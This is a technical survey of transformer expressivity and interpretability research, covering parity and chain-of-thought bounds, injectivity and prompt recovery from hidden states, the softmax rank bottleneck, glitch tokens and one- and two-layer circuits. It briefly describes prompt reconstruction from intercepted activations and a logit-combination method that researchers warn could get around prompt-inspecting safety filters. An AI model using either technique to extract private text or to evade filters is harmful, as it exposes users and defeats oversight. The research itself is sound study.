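Chiang and Cholak report that transformers do not learn parity in practice, even though suitable weights exist. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, attribute this to the shape of the training loss, drawing on earlier work by Hahn and Rofin. Weights that make the output sensitive to every bit lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, where a slight change to them destroys the solution. Training adjusts the weights in steps and rarely ends up in such a minimum when inputs are long. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence about what the architecture can do.

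A proof that no weights can solve a task usually concerns inputs of unbounded length. For any maximum length N, one can build a transformer that computes parity perfectly on all shorter strings. Hahn's result implies only that the number of layers or heads, or the size of the weights, must increase with N for the model to stay confident. Such a theorem guarantees that a particular model fails beyond some length, but that length may exceed the model's context window.

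Some limits on transformers apply only to prompts far longer than any real model can process. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out certain chains of L dependent look-ups in one forward pass if the prompt is long enough. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, "long enough" means about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. By contrast, the one-layer result on heads applies to short strings, where 32 heads without an MLP already fail at 33 bits.

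### Chain of thought as a running tally

A model that writes intermediate tokens can solve parity by keeping a tally. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the tally is 1, 1, 0, 1. The tally starts with the first input bit, and each later entry is 1 if the previous entry differs from the next input bit and 0 if they are the same. The last entry is 1, so the input has an odd number of ones.

Each forward pass now depends on only two tokens, the latest entry and the next bit. The model still has to find them in a long prompt, and with bounded attention scores its confidence in each entry falls as the prompt grows. Greedy decoding compensates by turning even a slight preference for 1 into a definite 1, which the next pass receives as input. Chiang and Cholak also found that multiplying the attention scores by log n keeps attention from spreading out when a head needs to focus on one position.

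The tally takes one step per bit, and Amiri and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better under hard attention. If the number of steps grew more slowly than the input, one could fix some of the bits so that they determined every intermediate token and the answer, while leaving most of the bits free. That is impossible for parity, because changing any free bit would reverse the answer. The proof does not apply to softmax attention with enough precision, where Chiang and Cholak's weights compute parity without intermediate steps.

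Training experiments gave a similar result. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th entry of the tally. The models succeeded for k up to about 3, so they could skip some steps but still needed a number proportional to the string's length.

For problems in general, the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the input. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a number of steps proportional to log n does not change the table's limits for softmax attention. With polynomially many steps, logarithmic precision and a variant of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The weights and the number of layers stay the same, but each new token passes through all the layers again, so the model can perform more operations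 in sequence as the text grows.

Meaningless tokens can also expand what a transformer can compute. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied models that receive filler such as "..." after the input. In their proof, each filler token acts as one gate or wire of a circuit, the position vectors store the circuit's layout, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. With polynomially many filler tokens, transformers of fixed precision can compute everything in AC0, and those of logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0. Without filler, the fixed-precision models London and Kanade consider cannot compute everything in AC0.

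Filler tokens allow more parallel computation but add no sequential steps, because the model processes them all at once. In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer causal transformers learned parity with filler tokens and appeared unable to without them. Amiri and colleagues found less benefit from filler, with rows of dots helping much less than the tally even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits.

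### When chain of thought helps on ordinary questions

In 2026, Kurtulush tested whether the same contrast appears outside artificial tasks. Three open models from 2024 answered questions from five standard tests, once directly and once with a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens. The limit for direct answers was 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, which asks for working code. Kurtulush used 800 questions from each test except HumanEval, which has 164. All runs used greedy decoding. Before most of the data came in, Kurtulush registered the hypotheses that a chain of thought would bring large gains on mathematics, which requires several dependent steps, and none on questions that mostly test knowledge.

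The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with a chain of thought.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
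| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Accuracy rose by 54 to 68 percentage points on the two mathematics tests and by at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Within tests, direct answers also became less accurate as problems required more steps, while accuracy with a chain of thought stayed roughly level. The programming results are harder to interpret because the smallest model did much worse with a chain of thought, and because a limit of 256 tokens leaves room for some intermediate work in the code itself.

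The tests are only loosely linked to circuit classes. Kurtulush assigned each test to a class by judgement, and when another language model classified the individual questions, it agreed poorly with those labels (a kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7). High scores on ARC-Challenge may also partly reflect questions that appeared in the training data. More fundamentally, GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and a sufficiently large model of fixed depth can carry out any fixed number of steps, so the architecture does not force these failures. The experiment shows what three sets of trained weights can do without generating intermediate steps, which researchers could learn only by running the models.

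### Different prompts give different final vectors

The parity results limit how much one token can affect the final vector in a long prompt. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that for almost all weights, any two different prompts give different final vectors, so changing one token always changes the vector at least slightly. A function with this property is called injective, and in principle one can recover its input from its output. The theorem applies to the final vector, not to the text the model writes, and many prompts can lead to the same answer.

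The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the weights θ as the variable:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r is the final vector, and h is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. The operations in a typical transformer, such as multiplication, exponentials, division and smooth activation functions, are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. So h is also real-analytic, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area.

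A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, the weights can pass the last token's embedding and position vector through to the end. If they differ earlier, one head can direct almost all its attention to the first position where they differ. The vocabulary and the context window are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of zero-volume sets also has zero volume.

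Training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution, so they have zero probability of landing in a set without volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent preserves this property. Outside an exceptional set without volume, a training step can stretch and bend regions of weight space but cannot flatten them to zero volume. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any fixed number of steps. The theorem covers training on random batches, but it is stated for plain gradient descent, and developers usually train large models with variants such as Adam.

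The three-token model described earlier doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions, because it has no position vectors. The prompts "A" and "A A" both produce the final vector (1, 0). Without position vectors, no choice of weights could separate them, because averaging identical values gives the same result however many there are.

### What "almost all" leaves open

Specific weights can still cause collisions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, for example, swapping one for the other changes nothing. The theorem shows that collisions have probability zero in a randomly initialised model, but it does not rule them out in a particular model, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for them directly.

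They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted vectors less than 10⁻⁶ apart as a collision, and found none at any layer they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors with every token in the vocabulary, which gave 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions. Models with weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits also produced no collisions on the 100,000 prompts.

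These tests cover a tiny share of possible prompts, and the theorem doesn't rule out collisions on real computers, because it assumes exact real numbers and computers store rounded ones. The final vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits in BF16, so at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different vectors exist. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length reaches about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts prompts more than 30 times as long. Some different prompts must therefore have identical final vectors in BF16. Most of these prompts are presumably gibberish, and nobody may ever come across a colliding pair.

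Rounding also affects the theorem because a computer can store only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has zero volume. A theorem about "almost all" weights can therefore be true even if it fails for every stored model. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between vectors, and under Hahn's assumptions the vectors for two prompts that differ in one early token get closer together as the prompts get longer. Exact injectivity suggests that collisions in a stored model are rare, but only tests can show how far apart its vectors are on the prompts that matter.

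### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm called SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the model's weights and one layer's vectors at every position, not just the last. Because of the causal mask, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search at each later position in turn.

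For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials, whereas searching through whole prompts could take V^T. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2, whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, requires at most about a million trials. The method also tolerates small errors in the vectors, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. The shortage of distinct vectors for long prompts matters much less here, because the method only has to tell apart the possible next tokens after a known beginning.

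SIPIT recovered all of 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, including ten made up of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. On compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per position on average.

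Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, obtained similar results with GPT-2 and a different search method. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding, rather than testing a real token at every step, until it reproduces the observed vector. It then searches for the nearest real tokens that also fit. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps. Most of its errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. On 100 prompts of the same kind, the published SIPIT code recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster.

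Prompt recovery matters for privacy because some systems run a model's early layers on a user's device and send only the activations to a server, on the assumption that nobody can read the text from them. Anyone who has the weights and intercepts the vectors at every position can recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that, in exact arithmetic, the final vector alone almost always identifies the prompt, but there is no known efficient method for recovering the prompt exactly from it.

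## What the token tables fix for every prompt

Every forward pass starts with the embedding matrix and ends with the unembedding matrix. Each is a table with V rows, one per token, and d weights per row, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. Some models use the same table for both. The tables are the same for every prompt, so we can draw some conclusions from them about prompts that nobody has tried. The shape of the unembedding matrix limits which logits a model can produce, and unusual rows in either table can point to tokens that the model hardly saw in training.

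### Why the logits span at most d dimensions

A model computes V logits from a final vector with only d entries. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, worked out the consequences. Take any N prompts and stack their final vectors to form an N-by-d matrix H. If W is the V-by-d unembedding matrix, the logits for all N prompts are

L = HWᵀ

Every row of L is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, so L has rank at most d. The logit vectors therefore lie in a space of at most d dimensions, no matter how many prompts there are or what the earlier layers compute.

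A model with four tokens and two dimensions shows how this restricts the probabilities. Let the unembedding rows be the corners of a square, with (1, 1) for P, (1, −1) for Q, (−1, −1) for R and (−1, 1) for S. The rows for P and R add up to zero, as do the rows for Q and S, so the logits satisfy z_P + z_R = z_Q + z_S for every prompt. After the softmax, this becomes p_P p_R = p_Q p_S. Suppose P and R each need a probability of 50% in some context. The left side would be 0.25 and the right side zero, so no final vector can produce these probabilities. If P and R are equally likely, the model can give them at most 25% each.

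Adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax's output, which gives the log-probabilities one extra dimension. The three-token model described earlier can produce any set of nonzero probabilities because its V equals d + 1. If V is larger than d + 1, the model cannot produce some distributions. Yang and colleagues proved that if the true log-probabilities of a language have a rank above d + 1, a model with this output layer must get the distribution wrong in at least one context.

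They also suspected that natural language has a very high rank, because the next word depends on context in many subtle ways. "North" often precedes "Korea" in international news, but rarely in a textbook on US history. They proposed averaging the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the rank limit because the logarithm of an average is not a linear function. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of news text, this reduced perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The models in this test were recurrent networks, an older design, with a d of a few hundred.

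### Tokens that can never rank first

The unembedding rows can also make it impossible for a token to have the highest logit. Consider four tokens with the rows (1, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−0.2, 0.1). The first three rows are the corners of a triangle, and the fourth lies inside it:

(−0.2, 0.1) = 0.4 (1, 0) + 0.35 (−1, 1) + 0.25 (−1, −1)

For any final vector, the fourth logit is therefore the same weighted average of the other three. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers it combines, so the fourth token never ranks first alone. It can only tie for first, which happens when the final vector is zero. Even a final vector that points in the fourth row's direction, such as (−2, 1), gives logits of −2, 3, 1 and 0.5, so the second token ranks first.

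Greedy decoding can never choose such a token, but random sampling can. In this example, the fourth token's probability can reach about 25.3%, when the other three have 29.9%, 26.1% and 18.7%. Some models add a fixed number, or bias, to each logit. A bias of 1 for the fourth token gives it the highest logit when the final vector is zero or close to zero, but not when the final vector is long.

Demeter and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and found evidence of it in small language models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that uses only the output weights. For a token t, it looks for a vector x that satisfies

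(w_i − w_t) · x + (b_i − b_t) < 0 for every other token i

where w_i is the row for token i and b_i its bias. Linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of inequalities, either finds such a vector or proves that none exists. This is slow for large vocabularies, so they first ran a quick search that settled most tokens, and used the exact method only for the rest.

Grivas and colleagues looked for tokens that can never get the highest score. They found none in seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, all from a group of 32 released by the University of Helsinki. Most of the tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognisable word stems. Such tokens become rarer as the number of dimensions, d, increases, because a token's row is less likely to lie inside the shape formed by the others. With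 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expect none once d exceeds about 30. The tested models had a d of 256 to 1,024, and many current models have several thousand dimensions, so such tokens are probably rare in those too, although training doesn't produce random rows.

If the test shows that no suitable vector exists, the token can't rank first for any prompt. The token might still never rank first even if such a vector exists, because the earlier layers may never produce one.

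### How much the rank limit matters

The limit has little effect on the most likely token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) shows that, with suitable weights, two dimensions are enough to give the top token the correct probability, whatever the size of the vocabulary. For example, if the unembedding rows are different points on a circle centred on the origin, any token can rank first, because it does so when the final vector points towards its row. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to the several most likely tokens, and shows that even a random unembedding matrix can give them accurate probabilities.

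More dimensions are needed when many tokens are equally likely. In the square example, P and Q can share nearly all the probability because an edge joins their corners, but P and R can't because theirs are opposite. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) generalises this to any number of tokens. Every group of k tokens can share the probability equally only if each group's rows form a face of the overall shape, which requires d ≥ 2k. For k = 1, the formula gives the two dimensions of the circle. A d of 4,096 is enough for groups of up to 2,048 tokens, assuming an ideal unembedding matrix and ideal final vectors. If the final vectors contain small errors, d must be larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of V/k.

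Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether the rank limit explains the errors of real models, using Pythia, a family of models with public training data. For about 84,000 pieces of text from that data, Izzo counted how often each token came next, then used an optimiser to fit logits of rank 2,560 to these frequencies. This rank is the d of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The optimiser could set the final vector for each piece of text freely, whereas a transformer has to compute it from the text. The rank limit was therefore the only constraint, and the result came much closer to the observed frequencies than even the largest trained Pythia model did.

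This counts against the idea that language has too high a rank for current models, at least on this sample. The sample is small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions the models made in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low rank would persist with more text. The trained models also did poorly on common pieces of text with many possible continuations, where one would expect the rank limit to matter. But Zucchet and colleagues show that distributions over many continuations also take up more of a model's capacity, take longer to learn and make training noisier, so a poor fit alone is not evidence of the rank limit.

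Models also have a low-rank structure that the unembedding matrix doesn't explain. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables with a row for each of up to 10,000 opening texts. Each row contained the logits after that text was followed by each of up to 10,000 continuations. The columns for one continuation have rank at most d. For n continuations, the limit rises to n × d, because each continuation leads to a different final vector. The tables were nevertheless close to matrices of much lower rank. The researchers found this pattern by running the models. It was absent at the start of training and emerged early on, so it depends on the trained weights.

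Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to continue a prompt without giving it to the model. They expressed the prompt's row of logits as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, then combined the model's outputs on those prompts in the same proportions. The resulting text was coherent, and they warn that the method might get around safety filters that inspect prompts.

### The output layer's effect on training

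The unembedding matrix may cause more trouble during training than afterwards. At each position, the training error is p − y, where p contains the model's V probabilities and y has a 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for the rest. The signal that reaches the earlier layers is Wᵀ(p − y), which has only d entries. In the square example, suppose all four tokens have a probability of 25% but P and R should have 50% each. The average error is (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) for P, Q, R and S, and multiplying it by Wᵀ gives zero, so the earlier layers get no signal from this error.

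Godey and Artzi measured this loss in models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that 95% to 99% of the error's magnitude disappeared. That figure probably overstates the harm, because no small change to the final vector could correct the lost part, and the unembedding matrix still receives the full error.

Their training experiments are stronger evidence. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same transformer layers but restricted the rank of the output layer to values from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with a sixteenth of the training text. A low rank also limits which distributions a model can represent, so to isolate the effect on training, they trained models on an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language. Models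 with 576 dimensions learned it with a small vocabulary but failed with 131,072 symbols at every learning rate tested, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in training.

A different output layer can avoid part of the problem. In October 2026, Godey and Artzi, in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second output component that points to an earlier position in the text and predicts that the token there will come next. The model mixes these predictions with the usual ones:

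p = (1 − λ) p_standard + λ p_copy

The mixing share λ depends on the context. Like the averaged softmaxes of Yang and colleagues, a mixture of probabilities need not obey the rank limit, so the limit is a property of the standard output layer, not of transformers in general. With 1.7 billion parameters, the new models reached the final loss of standard ones 1.25 to 2 times faster and scored 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher on average on common benchmarks. They were also better at predicting tokens that they did not copy.

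### Tokens that a model hardly saw in training

Developers often build the tokenizer from text that differs from the model's training data, so some tokens in the vocabulary may be rare or absent in training. These tokens, known as glitch tokens, may cause the model to give a bizarre answer when they appear in a prompt. In *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Llama-2-7B-chat answered "hello world" when asked to repeat "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files".

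*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces some of these tokens to their origins. GPT-2's vocabulary includes online usernames and pieces of them, such as "TheNitrome". In the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, several long tokens come from one document that repeats a string of dummy text. Other tokens are fragments left over from building longer ones. The tokenizer merges short pieces into longer ones and keeps both, even if the short piece almost never appears alone afterwards.

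The paper's main contribution is a way to find such tokens from the weights. The best indicator depends on whether the model has separate embedding and unembedding tables or one shared table.

With **separate tables**, a token's embedding row receives a training signal only when the token appears in the input. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step. If a row shrinks by 0.001% per step and receives no other updates, less than 1% of its original length remains after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, a row that receives no updates keeps its random starting value, which is usually small. The shortest embedding rows are therefore the most likely to be undertrained.

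With a **shared table**, every row changes at every step, because the softmax gives every token some probability. When token i is not the correct next token, training moves its row by −η p_i h, where h is the final vector and η is the step size. A token that is never correct only ever moves away from the final vectors, so the rows of all such tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo find that direction by averaging the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later. They then calculate each token's cosine distance from this average u:

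C_i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (‖w_i‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that the row points in almost the same direction as the unused ones.

How well these indicators work depends on how the model was trained. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained without weight decay, so its embedding lengths were not informative and the researchers had to use its unembedding rows. Pythia's training applied weight decay only to the rows in use at each step. Its unused rows did not shrink to nearly zero, although they were still shorter than most.

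### Checking the candidates by running the model

The indicators rank tokens but provide no natural cut-off. Land and Bartolo therefore took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and tested those tokens with three prompts that make almost any normal token very likely to come next. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input and gives many examples with the token. Another asks what the token means, and the third repeats it several times. The model generated three tokens for each prompt, and the researchers counted a tested token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1%.

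| Model | Vocabulary | Tables | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | Shared | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | Separate | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | Separate | 10 | 993 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | Separate | 20 | 639 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | Separate | 556 | 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | Separate | 2,450 | 2,966 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | Shared | 3,161 | 5,117 |
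| Command R+ | 255,029 | Shared | 75 | 5,012 |

Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The number depends heavily on how well the tokenizer matches the training data. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2. One of them is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known glitch token, which did not meet the criterion in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX has very few, probably because its developers built the tokenizer from the model's training data.

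OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators for OLMo v1.7 directly. Embedding length was closely related to how often a token appeared in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They also ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191. The 993 tokens with the shortest embeddings included 175 of these, so testing only those 993 would have found 92% of the confirmed tokens with 98% fewer tests. The test did not confirm the other 818. It confirmed all the tokens with the very shortest embeddings, but for most candidates the weights alone could not show whether the test would confirm them.

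The prompting test is also sometimes wrong. In the model Jamba, the marker that opens a text was common in training, but its highest probability in the test was about 10⁻⁸, because it appears only at the start of a text and the model never has to predict it. Other tokens pass the test but still cause errors in ordinary use.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

Wu and colleagues found that searching for short embeddings misses many glitch tokens. They counted a token as a glitch token if, with all three prompts asking the model to repeat it, the model ranked another token first. Their own method runs the model and uses gradients to choose which tokens to try, looking for ones that make the model uncertain about what comes next. They compared this method with embedding length on ten models, allowing each method 2,000 candidates.

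| Model | Found by embedding length | Found by searching for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of all ten models | 886 | 980 |

The number of glitch tokens also depends on the definition. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, tested 31,771 tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat with a single prompt and counted 4,743 failures, or 15%. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 in the base version of the same model. Wu and colleagues warn that results from a single prompt depend on its wording, so many of the 4,743 may be ordinary tokens that the model would repeat correctly if prompted differently.

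Larger models have glitch tokens too. Fan and colleagues give examples from DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 685 billion parameters. When asked to repeat "Azalera", it wrote "saysay". It gave the length of the nine-letter string "ennettuna" as 2. When asked to spell "ispiele", it wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The token "ispiele" is the end of the German word "Beispiele" ("examples"), so the model may have learned something about the token's meaning but not its spelling.

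Nobody could have predicted these answers from the embedding rows, because an embedding row enters at the start of the network and its effect on the answer depends on every layer after it. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Fan and colleagues found that the activations for glitch tokens and normal tokens differed more in later layers, especially inside the MLPs. The rank limit, by contrast, applies to every prompt because it concerns the last matrix multiplication, after which only the softmax remains.

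They also corrected many of the errors without changing the embeddings, by training small additions to the MLPs in some later layers. These additions switch on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. Across several models, they corrected an average of 87% of the glitch tokens.

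## Reading circuits from the weights of one- and two-layer models

The embedding and unembedding tables alone show little about what happens between them. In a very small model, researchers can multiply them by the weights in between to get new tables that relate tokens directly to other tokens. Elhage and colleagues did this for models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

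An attention head's score for positions t and s is the dot product of a query and a key. Writing out both vectors gives

q_t · k_s = (W_Q x_t)ᵀ(W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

The query-key matrix W_QK determines which positions the head attends to. The softmax turns the scores into shares a_ts, and the head then adds Σ_s a_ts W_OV x_s to the residual stream, where W_OV = W_O W_V. This output-value matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The token at position t affects the share that each earlier position gets, but not what that position contributes per unit of share.

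In a one-layer model, the vectors that a head copies are simply token embeddings, as long as position information enters only the queries and keys. Let E be a matrix with one column per token embedding, and U the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. Each head then has two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

- **EᵀW_QK E** gives an attention score for every pair of current token and earlier token, apart from the effect of position.
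- **U W_OV E** gives the change in every logit if the head attends fully to a given token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

### Expanding a one-layer model

The final vector is the last token's embedding e_t plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying this sum by U gives the logits:

z_t = U e_t + Σ_h Σ_s a^h_ts U W_OV^h e_s

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one path from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips the heads. Its contribution to the logits depends only on the last token, so it can only express which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds another term.

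The three-token model from earlier shows that the expansion is exact. Its direct table adds 1, 0 and 1 to the logits of A, B and C when the last token is A. Its head adds 0, 4 and 4 if it attends fully to B, and nothing if it attends fully to A. For the prompt "B A", each token gets half the attention, so the head adds 0, 2 and 2. Adding the two contributions gives logits of 1, 2 and 3, the same as in the full calculation.

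### From matrix entries to a prediction

In a one-layer model, the head terms mostly express patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current token and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, since other tokens can come between the first two. One of their examples is "keep … in mind". Suppose the prompt is "keep that in" and only three next tokens are possible, with these made-up table entries:

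| Next token | Direct table, from "in" | Output-value table, from "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 0 |
| mind | 1 | 4 |
| bay | 0 | 4 |

Without the head, the logits are 3, 1 and 0, so "the" has a probability of 84%, "mind" 11% and "bay" 4%. If the query-key table gives "keep" a score of 3, after the usual scaling, and "that" and "in" a score of 0, then "keep" receives e³/(e³ + 2), or 0.91, of the head's attention. If the other two tokens add nothing to the logits, the head adds 0.91 × 4 = 3.64 to the logits of "mind" and "bay". The probabilities become 12% for "the", 64% for "mind" and 24% for "bay".

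The high probability of "bay" is a mistake that arises because the head also has to predict "keep … at bay", and its output when it attends to "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by searching the tables for large entries. The direct table can only partly offset these errors, because its entries for "in" apply whether or not "keep" came earlier.

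Most of the heads in the study copied tokens. Some of this copying compensated for the tokenizer, which may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". A head could attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used the eigenvalues of the output-value table to detect copying without inspecting billions of entries. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying heads. The measure is imperfect because positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. For example, a table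 with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit.

Matrix entries also don't fully describe when a pattern takes effect, because tokens compete for attention. If the prompt about "keep" also contained a token with a score of 6 that wrote nothing, the share of attention on "keep" would fall from 0.91 to 0.05, and the head would add only 0.19 to "mind". Such tokens could switch a head off in computer code, for example. The head's entry for "keep … in mind" would be the same, so judging how often the entry matters requires knowing which other tokens tend to appear alongside "keep".

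### How two layers make an induction head

With two layers, a head can use what an earlier head wrote. The best-known result is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains A B and later A again, the head predicts B. It works as follows:

1. A head in the first layer attends from B to the token before it, and writes information about A into the residual stream at B's position.
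2. In the second layer, the query from the later A matches the key at B's position, because that key now contains information about A.
3. The second head therefore attends to B, and its output-value matrix copies B, which raises B's logit.

The algebra is the same as before, with one more matrix. Suppose the first head attends fully to the previous token. The vector at position s then contains e_s + W_OV¹ e_(s−1), where the superscript 1 marks the first-layer head. Multiplying this by the second head's query-key matrix W_QK² gives an attention score that includes the term

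e_tᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ e_(s−1)

This term compares the current token with the token before position s. In the prompt "A B C A", suppose the term adds 5 to the attention score at B's position and the other three scores are zero. B then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, of the attention. If full attention to B would raise B's logit by 4, this attention raises it by 3.9.

Because the match works for any token, the head can continue sequences that were not in the training data. Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which token usually follows which are useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

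Several signs of an induction head appear in products of weight matrices alone. The product W_QK² W_OV¹ is large relative to its two factors, which means the second head's keys take in much of what the first head writes. The table EᵀW_QK²W_OV¹E has mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if the head matches identical tokens, and so does the second head's output-value table, as expected if the head copies. Elhage and colleagues had picked out the heads by the size of the first product. A large product need not have positive eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues were additional evidence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that all the induction heads in these small models have both the matching term and the copying matrix. In models with position vectors, the product of those vectors with the first head's query-key matrix can also show a preference for the previous token.

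A software bug made Elhage and colleagues' original chart of links between heads show a different quantity from the one they intended. The corrected chart still showed the link to the previous-token head but also revealed others, including links from two induction heads to a head that attends to the last several tokens.

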